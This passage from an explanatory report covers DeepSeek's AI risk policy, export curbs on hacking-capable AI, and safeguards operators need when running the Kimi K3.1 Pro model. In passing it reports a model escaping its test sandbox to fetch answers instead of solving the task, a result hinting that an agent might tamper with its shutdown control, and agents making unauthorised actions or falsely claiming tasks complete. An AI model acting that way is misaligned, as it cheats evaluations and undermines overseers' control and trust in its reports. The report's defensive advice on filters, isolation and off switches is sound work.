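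DeepSeek's scheme leaves much to the company's judgement. ChinaTechNews notes that it sets no fixed numerical limits and does not commit DeepSeek to publishing its full safety analyses. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams that include management, product and operations, and may invite outside experts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

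It is also unclear whether the policy is in force. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies others had saved, reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. DeepSeek may be revising it or may have withdrawn it, so for now it is better evidence of what the company was considering than of its current rules.

观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent also plan to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards first. OpenAI applied this fixed threshold to a model whose weights it was not offering to the public.

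In October, the Chinese government proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with restrictions on AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. AsiaOne describes the measures as a draft open to public comment. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could affect later Kimi releases much more than Moonshot's own aim does.

### What operators must now provide

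Anyone who runs K3.1 Pro takes over the safety work that a hosting company would otherwise do. A tool that only summarises documents for staff needs little of it. An agent that can run commands, or a service open to the public, needs all of the following:

- **Accounts and records.** Each user should have a separate login, and the operator should keep a log of requests and of every command the agent runs. Without these, nobody can trace an incident or shut out the person responsible.
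- **Filters outside the model.** The government testers found that K3's safeguards didn't block attacks, and BB Arena recorded no refusals by K3.1 Pro in any of its 100 labs. A separate program should check requests and planned actions.
- **A closed network.** During a security test, K3 reached the open internet and fetched the answers instead of solving the task, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). An agent should be able to reach only the addresses its work requires.
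- **Narrow permissions.** The agent should have its own credentials with access to as little as possible. A person should approve payments, deletions and changes to live systems.
- **An independent off switch.** Concordia AI's result for DeepSeek is a reason to keep the shutdown control on a machine that the agent can't change.

Operators can test their system first without the filters and then with them, an idea from DeepSeek's policy. If the filters make a large difference, operators should treat a fault in them as an emergency and stop the agent until the fault is fixed.

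Tests of hacking ability don't show how a model behaves when nobody asks it to attack anything. 刘 reports that DeepSeek's policy similarly distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that tends to. The closest public measure of everyday behaviour is Arena's index, introduced in October, which covers unauthorised actions and false claims that a task is complete. Before connecting K3.1 Pro to real systems, an operator should check whether the index includes it and how it compares with the alternatives. A trial on harmless tasks is needed in any case, because the operator's tools and permissions determine what the agent can get wrong. Someone should then check the agent's reports against the logs.

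Organisations that never run K3.1 Pro can still be attacked by people who do. The government tests suggest that small networks with known, unpatched flaws are the most exposed, so installing security updates promptly is probably the most useful response.
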